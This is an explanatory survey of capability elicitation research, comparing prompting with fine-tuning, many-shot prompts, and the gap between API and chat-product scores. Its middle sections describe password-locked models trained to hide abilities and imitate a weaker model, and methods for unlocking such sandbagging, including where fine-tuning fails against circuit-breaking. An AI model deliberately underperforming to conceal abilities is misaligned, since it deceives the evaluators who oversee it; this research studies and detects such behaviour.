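A tester with 16 solved examples can either put them in the prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Many early comparisons used different models for the two methods, such as GPT-3 for prompting and a model 500 times smaller for fine-tuning. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used the same models and the same number of examples for both.

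The researchers tested seven sizes of OPT, a family of open base models, with ten sets of 16 examples. Two of the tasks, RTE and MNLI, require a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers tested the models on new questions from the same datasets and on HANS, whose sentence pairs mislead a model that relies only on shared words. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" has the same words as "The judge thanked the lawyer", but neither follows from the other.

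The table shows how many points higher the models scored on average with fine-tuning than with prompting. A minus sign means they scored higher with prompting.

| Model size | RTE | MNLI | HANS, after RTE examples | HANS, after MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 1 | −1 | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 0 | −3 | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | 1 | −6 | −2 | 0 |

On ordinary questions, fine-tuning helped the 2.7-billion-parameter model, but the larger models did about as well or better with the examples in the prompt. On HANS, fine-tuning worked far better than prompting for the two middle sizes and no better for the largest.

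Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beat prompting at 30 billion parameters on both kinds of question. With 16 examples, their averages support this only for HANS, and only when they chose when to stop training by the score on HANS itself. Fine-tuning then led by 6 to 10 points, but some of that lead may be luck, as it may be when a tester reports the best of many prompts. They acknowledge that choosing this way is unrealistic, and in one set of runs they found that 50 labelled questions were enough to identify a good stopping point. But adding those 50 questions to the original 16 gives the tester 66 labelled examples, so the comparison with a 16-example prompt is no longer equal.

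The OPT models couldn't have fit 66 examples in a prompt, since even 32 RTE examples exceed their 2,048-token limit. Fine-tuning has no such limit, and the larger models kept improving as the number of training examples rose to 128.

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* reports a clearer advantage for fine-tuning. The researchers took T0, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on many tasks phrased as requests, and fine-tuned it on 20 to 70 examples from each of nine datasets not used in that training.

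| Model and method | Accuracy on the nine datasets |
|---|---|
| T0, fine-tuned | 72.4% |
| T0, zero-shot | 66.9% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), few-shot | 66.6% |

Fine-tuning raised T0's score by 5.5 points. This is a better measure of what the method adds than the paper's headline result, which is that fine-tuned T0 beat few-shot GPT-3 by about six points. T0 and GPT-3 are different models, and T0 had already matched GPT-3 before fine-tuning, without being given any examples.

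Demonstrations lowered T0's accuracy below the 66.9% it scored without them, and adding more lowered it further. The researchers think this is because T0's earlier training had used prompts without demonstrations. T0's few-shot score therefore understated the best elicited score by more than 5.5 points. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because the researchers developed their method on the same nine datasets, though with a smaller version of T0. They later applied the method unchanged to the RAFT benchmark, where it beat GPT-3 by 13 points.

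The training also cost only about $2 at 2022 prices. It took half an hour on one graphics processor and needed roughly as much computation as getting 20 answers from GPT-3 with demonstrations in the prompt. Anyone who has a model's weights could afford this, so evaluators measuring the best score they can elicit from an open model should normally allow fine-tuning.

These two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The larger OPT models could learn from demonstrations in the prompt, so fine-tuning on the same examples added little on ordinary questions, whereas T0 could benefit from the examples only through fine-tuning. Many of today's post-trained models handle demonstrations well, so T0's gap between few-shot prompting and fine-tuning is a poor estimate of theirs.

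### Hundreds or thousands of demonstrations

Later models can take in far more text than GPT-3 and OPT. A typical demonstration in the T0 experiments was 98 tokens long. About 20 of these fit into GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, while about 1,300 would fit into the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 can take. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that in 2024 two groups, Agarwal et al. and Bertsch et al., improved substantially on few-shot prompting in various tasks by using hundreds or even thousands of demonstrations.

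Improvement that continues after hundreds of demonstrations is hard to explain if demonstrations only tell the model which of a few familiar tasks to do. In the earlier example with capitals and largest cities, each demonstration multiplied the odds of the right task by four. After five demonstrations, the probability of the right answer is 79.5%, and more demonstrations can't raise it above 80%. A model that keeps improving after hundreds is probably either learning something new from them or distinguishing between many very similar tasks, such as slightly different ways of grading an essay.

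Many-shot prompts should therefore help most when the answers follow a convention that is hard to state. They should help less with school arithmetic, where several post-trained models did no better with up to 16 worked solutions than with none.

Published many-shot scores may also understate what such prompts can achieve. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, researchers usually pick the demonstrations at random and reuse them for every question, though few have checked whether this works best.

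A prompt with $k$ demonstrations also takes roughly $k+1$ times as much computation as the question alone, unless the software stores and reuses its work on the demonstrations. A company with a thousand sorted complaints may find this worthwhile, but someone typing a question into a chat product won't have that many examples ready.

### Models with a known hidden ability

If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 60% to 70%, nobody can tell whether 70% is its limit or a better method would reach 90%. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

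The score with the password proves that the model has the ability, a ground truth that is missing for ordinary models. A method's success is then the share of the gap between the locked and password scores that it closes, much like the recovered share for task vectors.

If a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 40 of the 50 percentage points in the gap, or 80%. This figure can exceed 100%, because the score with the password may not be the highest the model could reach.

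Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to hide their abilities on four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred examples. The researchers suggest that the long-answer tasks needed fewer because a written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

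On MMLU, few-shot prompting sometimes left a gap that fine-tuning closed. This is direct evidence that a few-shot score can understate an ability a model certainly has. But the researchers made this outcome more likely by putting a correct demonstration in the prompt when they trained the MMLU lock, so the model learned to answer badly despite seeing one.

The quality of the training examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore question an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude to look for dangerous capabilities. If a model is more capable than anyone who can write examples for it, fine-tuning on those examples may underestimate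 what it can do.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to recognise good answers but no examples of them. It recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining errors, provided the locked model already got enough answers right. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that correct solutions were rare, which left little to reward.

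### Why locked models may be easier to unlock

A password lock may be simpler than whatever keeps an ordinary model from showing what it can do, because the locked model only has to learn to answer well when the password is present and badly when it isn't. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained most of their models to do the tasks especially well when unlocked, which probably made the hidden behaviour easy to bring back. They warn that an ordinary model that isn't deliberately hiding its ability may need many more examples.

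To check whether their results depended on adding the lock late in training, they trained tiny models with the lock from the beginning, on a task of applying simple functions to numbers. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as similar models locked by fine-tuning, but the total was still small. This makes the main result somewhat more credible, though the toy task is very different from writing code.

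We can also learn little from the models about attackers who add tools or fine-tune extensively, since those methods can give a model abilities that no prompt could bring out.

### Which methods unlock a model

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of eliciting hidden abilities from models. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out these abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

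Le and colleagues dispute the conclusion about steering. Their alternative, reference-grafting, sets one component of the activation to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than shifting the activation by a fixed amount. They tested it on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | Recovered gap, lowest to highest of the eleven models |
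|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Setting the component to its honest value | 94% to 101% |
| Setting the component to zero | 6% to 101% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0% to 3% |

In these models, the lock behaved like a switch. In the model examined most closely, accuracy hardly changed until the component was more than halfway to its honest value, and then rose steeply. Smaller adjustments therefore did almost nothing, which may be why simpler steering failed. The method also worked on two of the password-locked models Hofstätter and colleagues released, with recoveries of 94% and 99%, but recovered only 44% on a third model.

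These results show that steering can work, but the comparison with fine-tuning isn't quite fair. Le and colleagues found the honest value by recording the model's activations while the password was in the prompt, and a real evaluator wouldn't have the password. Without it, steering recovered only about 28% on a test of hazardous knowledge. On code, steering recovered 92% to 105% in three specialised models, but only 39% in a general-purpose model, which also lost much of its normal ability.

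Neither method reliably unlocked models protected by circuit-breaking, a stronger defence that disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. Grafting recovered nothing and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the models still did well with the password. So a developer who fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement can't be sure the ability is absent.

The scoring method also made a large difference on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. When Le and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap. When they let the model write, much of the text was incoherent, and they put the genuine recovery at 35%. Scoring an elicited model by its answer letters can therefore make it look much more usable than it is.

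### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a sceptic can object that the higher score reflects new learning. If so, the few-shot score was accurate for the original model. In the password experiments, the researchers knew that the model already had the ability, but with ordinary models they have to infer it.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as training that only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, and capability creation as training that gives it abilities previously out of its reach. The paper warns against assuming that supervised fine-tuning always elicits and reinforcement learning always creates. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may teach something new, for instance, while reinforcement learning brought out abilities that Greenblatt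 and colleagues had deliberately hidden.

The definition suggests sampling many answers from the original model. Suppose it solves a problem in 2% of attempts and a fine-tuned version solves it in 80%. A single attempt by the original model will almost always fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

Sampling the original model many times can show whether it already had an ability before fine-tuning. If it occasionally succeeds, fine-tuning has made a rare success common. If it fails 1,000 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.3% but may not be zero, so the test can't prove that training created the ability. The test is also useless for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses will soon pick the right letter by chance.

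Another approach is to use very few training examples. The correct letters for 300 four-option questions contain at most 600 bits of information, about as much as a sentence of 75 characters, so they can't contain the facts needed to answer thousands of other questions. If a model's score on new factual questions jumps after such training, the model almost certainly contained most of the answers already. The argument is weaker for rules that are easy to learn, because a few examples could teach a model that "foo" means negative, and one could teach it an answer format.

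Conversely, an ability that took many examples to appear is not necessarily new. The MMLU models needed a few hundred examples to show knowledge they certainly had. The practice material that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used to put models on an equal footing is harder to judge, because hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems could reveal skill the models already had and also teach them a good deal.

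Researchers can also train a model on one subject and test it on another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and that training on either code or mathematics helped with both. On MMLU, the result depended on the training subject. Biology examples can't supply the facts for a law exam, so a large gain on the exam after training on them suggests the model already knew some law. But training in one subject can teach general habits, such as checking each step, that help in another.

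Locked models probably make transfer look easier than it usually is. Le and colleagues found that a single adjustment worked out on school science questions also brought out hidden biology knowledge, which suggests that one mechanism controlled both. An ordinary model may fail at code and at law for unrelated reasons, and then fixing one problem won't fix the other. A failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that the gains in the first subject were new learning.

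In a stricter version of the test, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on bad answers from the weak model, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The models can't have learned to do better by imitating worse answers, so the training must have disturbed the lock. The researchers think this side effect accounts for little of the improvement from training on good examples.

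*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for distinguishing teaching from elicitation, with precise definitions and toy models. Such a measure could eventually replace rules of thumb about how many examples are too many. For now, the most convincing evidence of elicitation is a large gain from examples that couldn't have supplied the missing knowledge. By that standard, fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a few-shot prompt misses, but nobody knows how much of T0's 5.5-point gain came from elicitation.

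When a model's weights are published, the abilities that fine-tuning adds count as well as those it reveals, because other people can do the training themselves. Only the abilities that training reveals should count when judging the model as it stands.

### The software around the model

Changing the harness can raise a score without changing the model's weights. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes findings from two organisations. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, observed that models that fail a task zero-shot, with no tools or supporting software, often succeed with a better set-up. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, found that on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version.

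If METR's result holds more widely, a tester with an older model and a good set-up may get better results than one with a newer model and a bare prompt. But elicitation also includes choices such as the prompt and reasoning mode, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the software alone.

Several small disadvantages can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this by multiplying the share of performance that remains after each. If nine separate choices, such as leaving out tools or turning off reasoning, each keep 90% of what the model could do, the combined result is

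$$0.9^9 \approx 39\%$$

If each loss leaves 95% of performance, 63% remains in total. This assumes the losses are independent, which they rarely are, because longer reasoning can make up for missing tools and vice versa. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate some of these losses from published scores on a programming benchmark and arrive at about 12% of top performance. Four of the comparisons behind that estimate also switch to an older or weaker model, so the 12% doesn't reflect poor elicitation alone.

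### What academic papers report

Readers need to know how researchers tested a model to judge how much its score might understate what it can do. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the tests.

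The tested models were also well behind the best ones available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points below the leading model at the time of testing, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. However, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the testing date for most papers. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a known index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The larger figure may therefore be too high, or the papers that report dates may be unusually careful.

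About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini on clinical diagnosis with a bare prompt, no reasoning and no tools, and a newspaper then reporting that AI fails at diagnosis. They didn't rerun the studies, so they don't know how many results would change with a newer model or better elicitation. A paper that doesn't mention its settings may also have used good ones, but readers can't tell.

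## Whether deployed systems reach their evaluation scores

Most people use a language model through a product such as ChatGPT, in which the developer has put other software around the model and users write prompts that no tester has checked. The accuracy these users get, called the deployment score, can differ from a few-shot score for several reasons at once.

| What changes in a product | Usual effect on accuracy |
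|---|---|
| System instructions, which the developer places before every conversation | Up or down, depending on the task |
| Memory of the user's earlier chats | More variation between users, perhaps slightly lower accuracy |
| Routing, in which the product chooses the version of the model that answers | Up or down, depending on the version |
| Tools such as web search and running code | Up, mainly on recent facts and calculations |
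| Safeguards | Down where the model refuses to answer |
| A user who gives no demonstrations and may leave out facts | Usually down, but up for models that demonstrations distract |

Safeguards affect few subjects, but they can lower scores in those subjects substantially. On the laboratory test described earlier, refusals may have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score by up to 27 points. Routing is the hardest of these factors to study, because companies don't generally reveal which version of a model produced a given answer.

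### The same prompts in a chat product and an API

Jennifer Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the product alone, without users. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to seven chat systems and to the closest matching models through APIs, the programming interfaces that most testers use. The systems were two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini.

Six of the nine benchmarks were shortened versions of standard tests, with 858 questions in total. The other three were BBQ, a test for social stereotypes; AA-Omniscience, a set of expert-level factual questions; and AITA, a test of flattery. In AITA, a model is given each side of a quarrel in turn and fails if it tells both people they are right. For four of the tests, the researchers' software typed demonstrations into the chat window along with the question. The averages below cover all seven systems.

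| Test | Demonstrations | API average | Product average | API's lead, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 25 | 99.0% | 98.6% | −0.3 to 1.2 points |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 5 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 0.1 to 5.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 10 | 94.4% | 93.5% | −3.1 to 3.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5 | 94.7% | 93.2% | −0.4 to 4.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0 | 92.0% | 89.1% | 0.0 to 8.7 |
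| WinoGrande (filling in a blank) | 0 | 93.8% | 88.5% | −1.7 to 19.0 |
| BBQ | 0 | 93.3% | 91.1% | −2.5 to 4.6 |
| AA-Omniscience | 0 | 49.9% | 46.0% | 1.7 to 9.8 |
| AITA | 0 | 79.1% | 67.2% | −3.0 to 28.4 |

The products scored 3.4 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Every system did worse in the product overall, by 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking, 2.4 for both GPT 5.3 Instant and Claude Opus 4.6, 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.3 for Gemini 3 Flash Fast and 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking.

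Much of the average drop comes from AITA, which doesn't measure ability in the usual sense. Without AITA, the average drop is about 2.3 points. It is about 1.1 points on the four tests with demonstrations and 3.6 on the other four. Demonstrations may make a model less sensitive to whatever the product adds, but the tests with demonstrations were also easy for these models, which left less room for a difference. Models scored nearly the same on few-shot prompts pasted into a chat product in spring 2026 as they did through the API.

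Chat products can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers asked each question five times on both sides. To reduce other sources of noise, they submitted the prompts within seconds of each other and turned off memory and personalisation. They also turned off tools in ChatGPT and Claude, and told Gemini not to search because its search can't be turned off. The same software extracted the answers from both sides, and a researcher who checked 1,280 of its decisions agreed with 98.7% of them. Accuracy had almost no relation to the time of day. Accounts on the same plan did not differ significantly, although one of three ChatGPT accounts scored 90.7% on BBQ while the other two scored about 94%.

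Of the 63 combinations of system and test, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and the API scored higher in 40 of those. The count of 42 is probably somewhat too high, because the calculation doesn't allow the size of the gap to vary from question to question. For example, it treats GPT 5.3 Instant's 2.8-point drop on MMLU as significant, although the standard error across the five runs is 2.4 points. The two cases where the product scored significantly higher were GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag and BBQ.

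The products were also slightly less consistent. When a system answered the same question twice, its answers were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the product and 96.9% through the API.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the products' behaviour through the API by adding system instructions that had circulated publicly. This made the models about as inconsistent as the products, but the average absolute difference in accuracy between the API and the products only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% on HellaSwag through the API, 63.0% with the added instructions and 91.3% in the product, so the circulated instructions may well have been incomplete or out of date. Changing the sampling settings made no significant difference, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight cases. The products may also run slightly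 different versions of the models, which outsiders can't check.

The ranking of the seven systems carried over well on AA-Omniscience (rank correlation 0.96), where their API scores ran from 14% to 63%. On MMLU, where they all scored between 93% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. Similarly, when testers change a prompt's format, systems with close scores change places but strong systems stay ahead of weak ones.

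The paper also compares the loss from using a product with the loss from going back a full model version. That comparison is misleading because, although GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 without reasoning differed by 4.5 points on a typical test, the newer model scored lower on eight of the nine tests and 1.3 points lower on average.

### Memory and the individual user

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also sent the prompts through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old. Unlike the API runs, the users' accounts may have included memories of earlier chats.

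Recommendations varied much more between users than between API runs. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, the API named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. A personalised product is supposed to vary its recommendations, so the variation is not a sign of lower quality.

Only two of the prompts were exam questions with a factual answer. Both came from the college medicine part of MMLU, and the researchers had picked them because the models' answers already varied. On one of them, the users' chats produced all four possible answers. The field study therefore shows that answers became less consistent, but we can't estimate from two unstable questions how much accuracy changed on a whole exam.

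The researchers simulated ten users on 514 MMLU questions by adding either a stranger's chat history or an invented personal profile to the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored lower with these additions than in any of its runs without them, while GPT-4o mini's scores mainly became more spread out. The range between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. But a stranger's chat history is a crude substitute for a product's memory, which is at least about the person asking.

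Memory may not explain all the variation between real users either, since chat products are less consistent than APIs even with memory off. About half of the people who began the survey dropped out, and some of the rest didn't follow the instructions. Participants were supposed to start a new chat for each prompt, but four of the 32 usable chat links the researchers checked contained earlier conversation.

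### Exam questions in conversation

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) let participants write their own prompts, which neither of the previous two studies did. The researchers took 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement and recruited 650 people online for the main study. Participants answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and earned ten cents per correct answer.

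The researchers also tested the models without people. In the few-shot version, the model saw five demonstrations and had to reply with a single letter. In the "free-text" version, it received the question and options with no other instructions and could write whatever it liked, and another model then extracted the answer. These are the results for GPT-4o, using the participants who could go straight to the chatbot:

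| Subject | Few-shot, letter only | Free text | People alone | People with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 74% | 99% | 78% | 92% |
| High school mathematics | 49% | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| College mathematics | 44% | 73% | 28% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics | 96% | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios | 80% | 72% | 73% | 79% |

On high school mathematics, the few-shot score was 21 points below what people achieved with GPT-4o, and on physics it was 12 points above. This is probably because a model that must answer with a single letter can't work through a calculation, as Reynolds and McDonell had suspected of GPT-3, while a conceptual physics question often needs no calculation. In mathematics, the few-shot score understated what the model could do by even more than it understated what people achieved with it. In physics, it was close to the free-text score.

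People using GPT-4o scored 7 to 21 points lower than the model did alone when answering in free text, in every subject except moral scenarios. In mathematics, switching from the few-shot test to the more natural free-text test would have replaced an underestimate of people's results with an overestimate.

People using Llama scored above its few-shot score in all five subjects, by 10 to 43 points, though the physics difference wasn't statistically significant. People's own knowledge explains some of this difference. On moral scenarios, they scored 72% with Llama, whose few-shot score was 31%, but 79% with no chatbot. Their knowledge also narrowed the difference between the models. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points on free text but by only 9 when people used them.

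Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations to find out where they went wrong. Users asked the question almost exactly as the exam worded it, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of the conversations. Many users asked a related but different question, or left out a number that a mathematics problem needed.

The most useful cases are the over 300 conversations in which the user got the question wrong even though GPT-4o answered it correctly in all 50 free-text attempts. GPT-4o gave the user the right answer in 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. So in most of them, the user never saw the right answer that the model could have given.

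Conversation also sometimes helped. When users correctly answered questions that GPT-4o almost always got wrong on its own, the model had given them the right answer 49% of the time, which suggests that their wording or follow-up questions had drawn it out. People who answered a question alone and then again with a chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

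The experiment probably exaggerates how much people leave out. It disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to retype long questions they hadn't come up with. A student with the exam on screen could paste it in and get close to the free-text score. But a person with a real problem has no complete, carefully worded question to paste.

### Medical advice and customer service

People rarely present a medical problem as a complete question. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, the three language models did well on the scenarios by themselves, but people using them were no better than a control group at choosing an appropriate course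 of action and worse at identifying relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues found that people and models exchanged incomplete information, and people had trouble using the models' suggestions. The scenarios were simulated, so participants had no symptoms of their own to check against the chatbot's questions. Nobody seems to have replicated the study with the newest models, and better follow-up questions from the model might improve the results.

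Medical training doesn't guarantee that people benefit from using a language model. *Exploring patient trust* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone. Medical students gained much more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants. The top diagnosis given by students with a language model was correct 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

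One possible explanation is that a model helps most when the person knows which findings to report but doesn't know the disease. Members of the public may not know which findings to report, and experienced physicians may already have a diagnosis in mind. The trials used different cases and models, so comparing them can't test this explanation.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar loss when people deal with a customer-service agent. The study used 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model normally plays the customer. In the study, 451 real people played the customer instead, with the same goals as the simulated customer and the same agent, based on GPT-5.2.

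The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The higher figure is the best result from 31 simulators, so it is probably partly due to luck, but the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was lower with simulators built on four models specially trained to imitate users, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions.

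Real customers made the agent's work harder in ways a benchmark easily misses. They often gave details bit by bit, while simulated customers tended to state everything at the start. Short messages made up 29% of what real customers sent, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. Real customers also complained more openly when something went wrong.

These success rates depend on whether the final database matched the expected one, which is a poor measure of whether customers got what they wanted. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The comparison between real and simulated customers is still informative because Zhou and colleagues applied the same check to both.

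### When the product does better than the bare model

A product can also score higher than its model does in a plain test if the product lets the model reason for longer. Jennifer Wang and colleagues collected figures that include an example, although they don't present it as one. They ran GPT 5.4 through the API with reasoning off and on, and in ChatGPT as GPT 5.4 Thinking.

| Test | API, reasoning off | API, reasoning on | ChatGPT, reasoning on |
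|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (10 demonstrations) | 81.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| MMLU (5 demonstrations) | 90.4% | 95.7% | 91.8% |
| AA-Omniscience | 49.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| WinoGrande | 85.4% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Average of all nine tests | 84.7% | 89.7% | 84.7% |

On HellaSwag, ChatGPT scored 12 points higher than the same model without reasoning, even though both got the same ten demonstrations. A few-shot score from the model without reasoning would have understated ChatGPT's accuracy by those 12 points. ChatGPT also led by 5.5 points on AA-Omniscience.

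Averaged over all nine tests, reasoning raised the model's score by five points, but using the model through ChatGPT lowered it by five, back to the score without reasoning. This exact match is partly due to chance, because ChatGPT's score on WinoGrande varied widely from run to run. Excluding that test, ChatGPT scored 1.3 points higher than the model without reasoning. The two API settings were also run in separate batches, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

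Search and code execution might bring larger gains, but they were turned off in the study. The best evidence on code execution comes from tests outside chat products, such as the condensed-matter physics benchmark on which Claude models did much better once they could run programs. Ordinary users get the same benefit only if the product uses the tool for their question, and a test with the tool always available doesn't measure whether it does.

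### Three causes of a shortfall

A person using a chatbot may get a question wrong that the model can answer alone, for several reasons. The person may not have asked for what they needed, or may have left out necessary facts. The product may have used a weaker version of the model or limited it with a safeguard. Or the model may have given the right answer and the person rejected or misunderstood it.

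Elicitation is the problem only when a better prompt would have produced the right answer. A user can't get around a routing decision by describing a problem more clearly. If the right answer is already on the screen, the model has shown the ability, whatever the user does next.

For questions with a single right answer, a simple equation separates what happens before the answer appears from what happens after it:

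$$D = ak + (1-a)s$$

Here $a$ is the share of conversations in which the model gives the right answer, and $k$ is the share of those in which the user accepts it. In the remaining conversations, the user gets the question right with probability $s$.

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when it sees them in full, but only 70% in conversation with users. Users accept 90% of its right answers and solve 20% of the questions it gets wrong themselves. The deployment score is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. If users accepted every right answer, the score would rise to 76%. If they instead asked well enough for the model to answer 95% correctly, it would rise to about 87%. Most of the shortfall in this example comes from how users ask their questions, so teaching them to trust the model more would help less than teaching them to ask better.

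The ChatBench conversations allow a rough version of this calculation with real people. When GPT-4o was reliable alone but the user still failed, the answer had appeared in the conversation in 36% of cases, which suggests the problem was how the user handled it. The other 64% probably come mostly from how users asked, because the experiment used a plain chat window with few of the features added in commercial products. Chang and colleagues also found that in 69% of all these failures, the user's first real message didn't closely reword the exam question.

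In a commercial product, a tester could separate the causes by replaying failed conversations through the API. If the user's own messages get the right answer, the product is probably at fault. If they fail but the full question succeeds, the user's wording is the likelier cause. The tester would have to run each replay several times to rule out chance.
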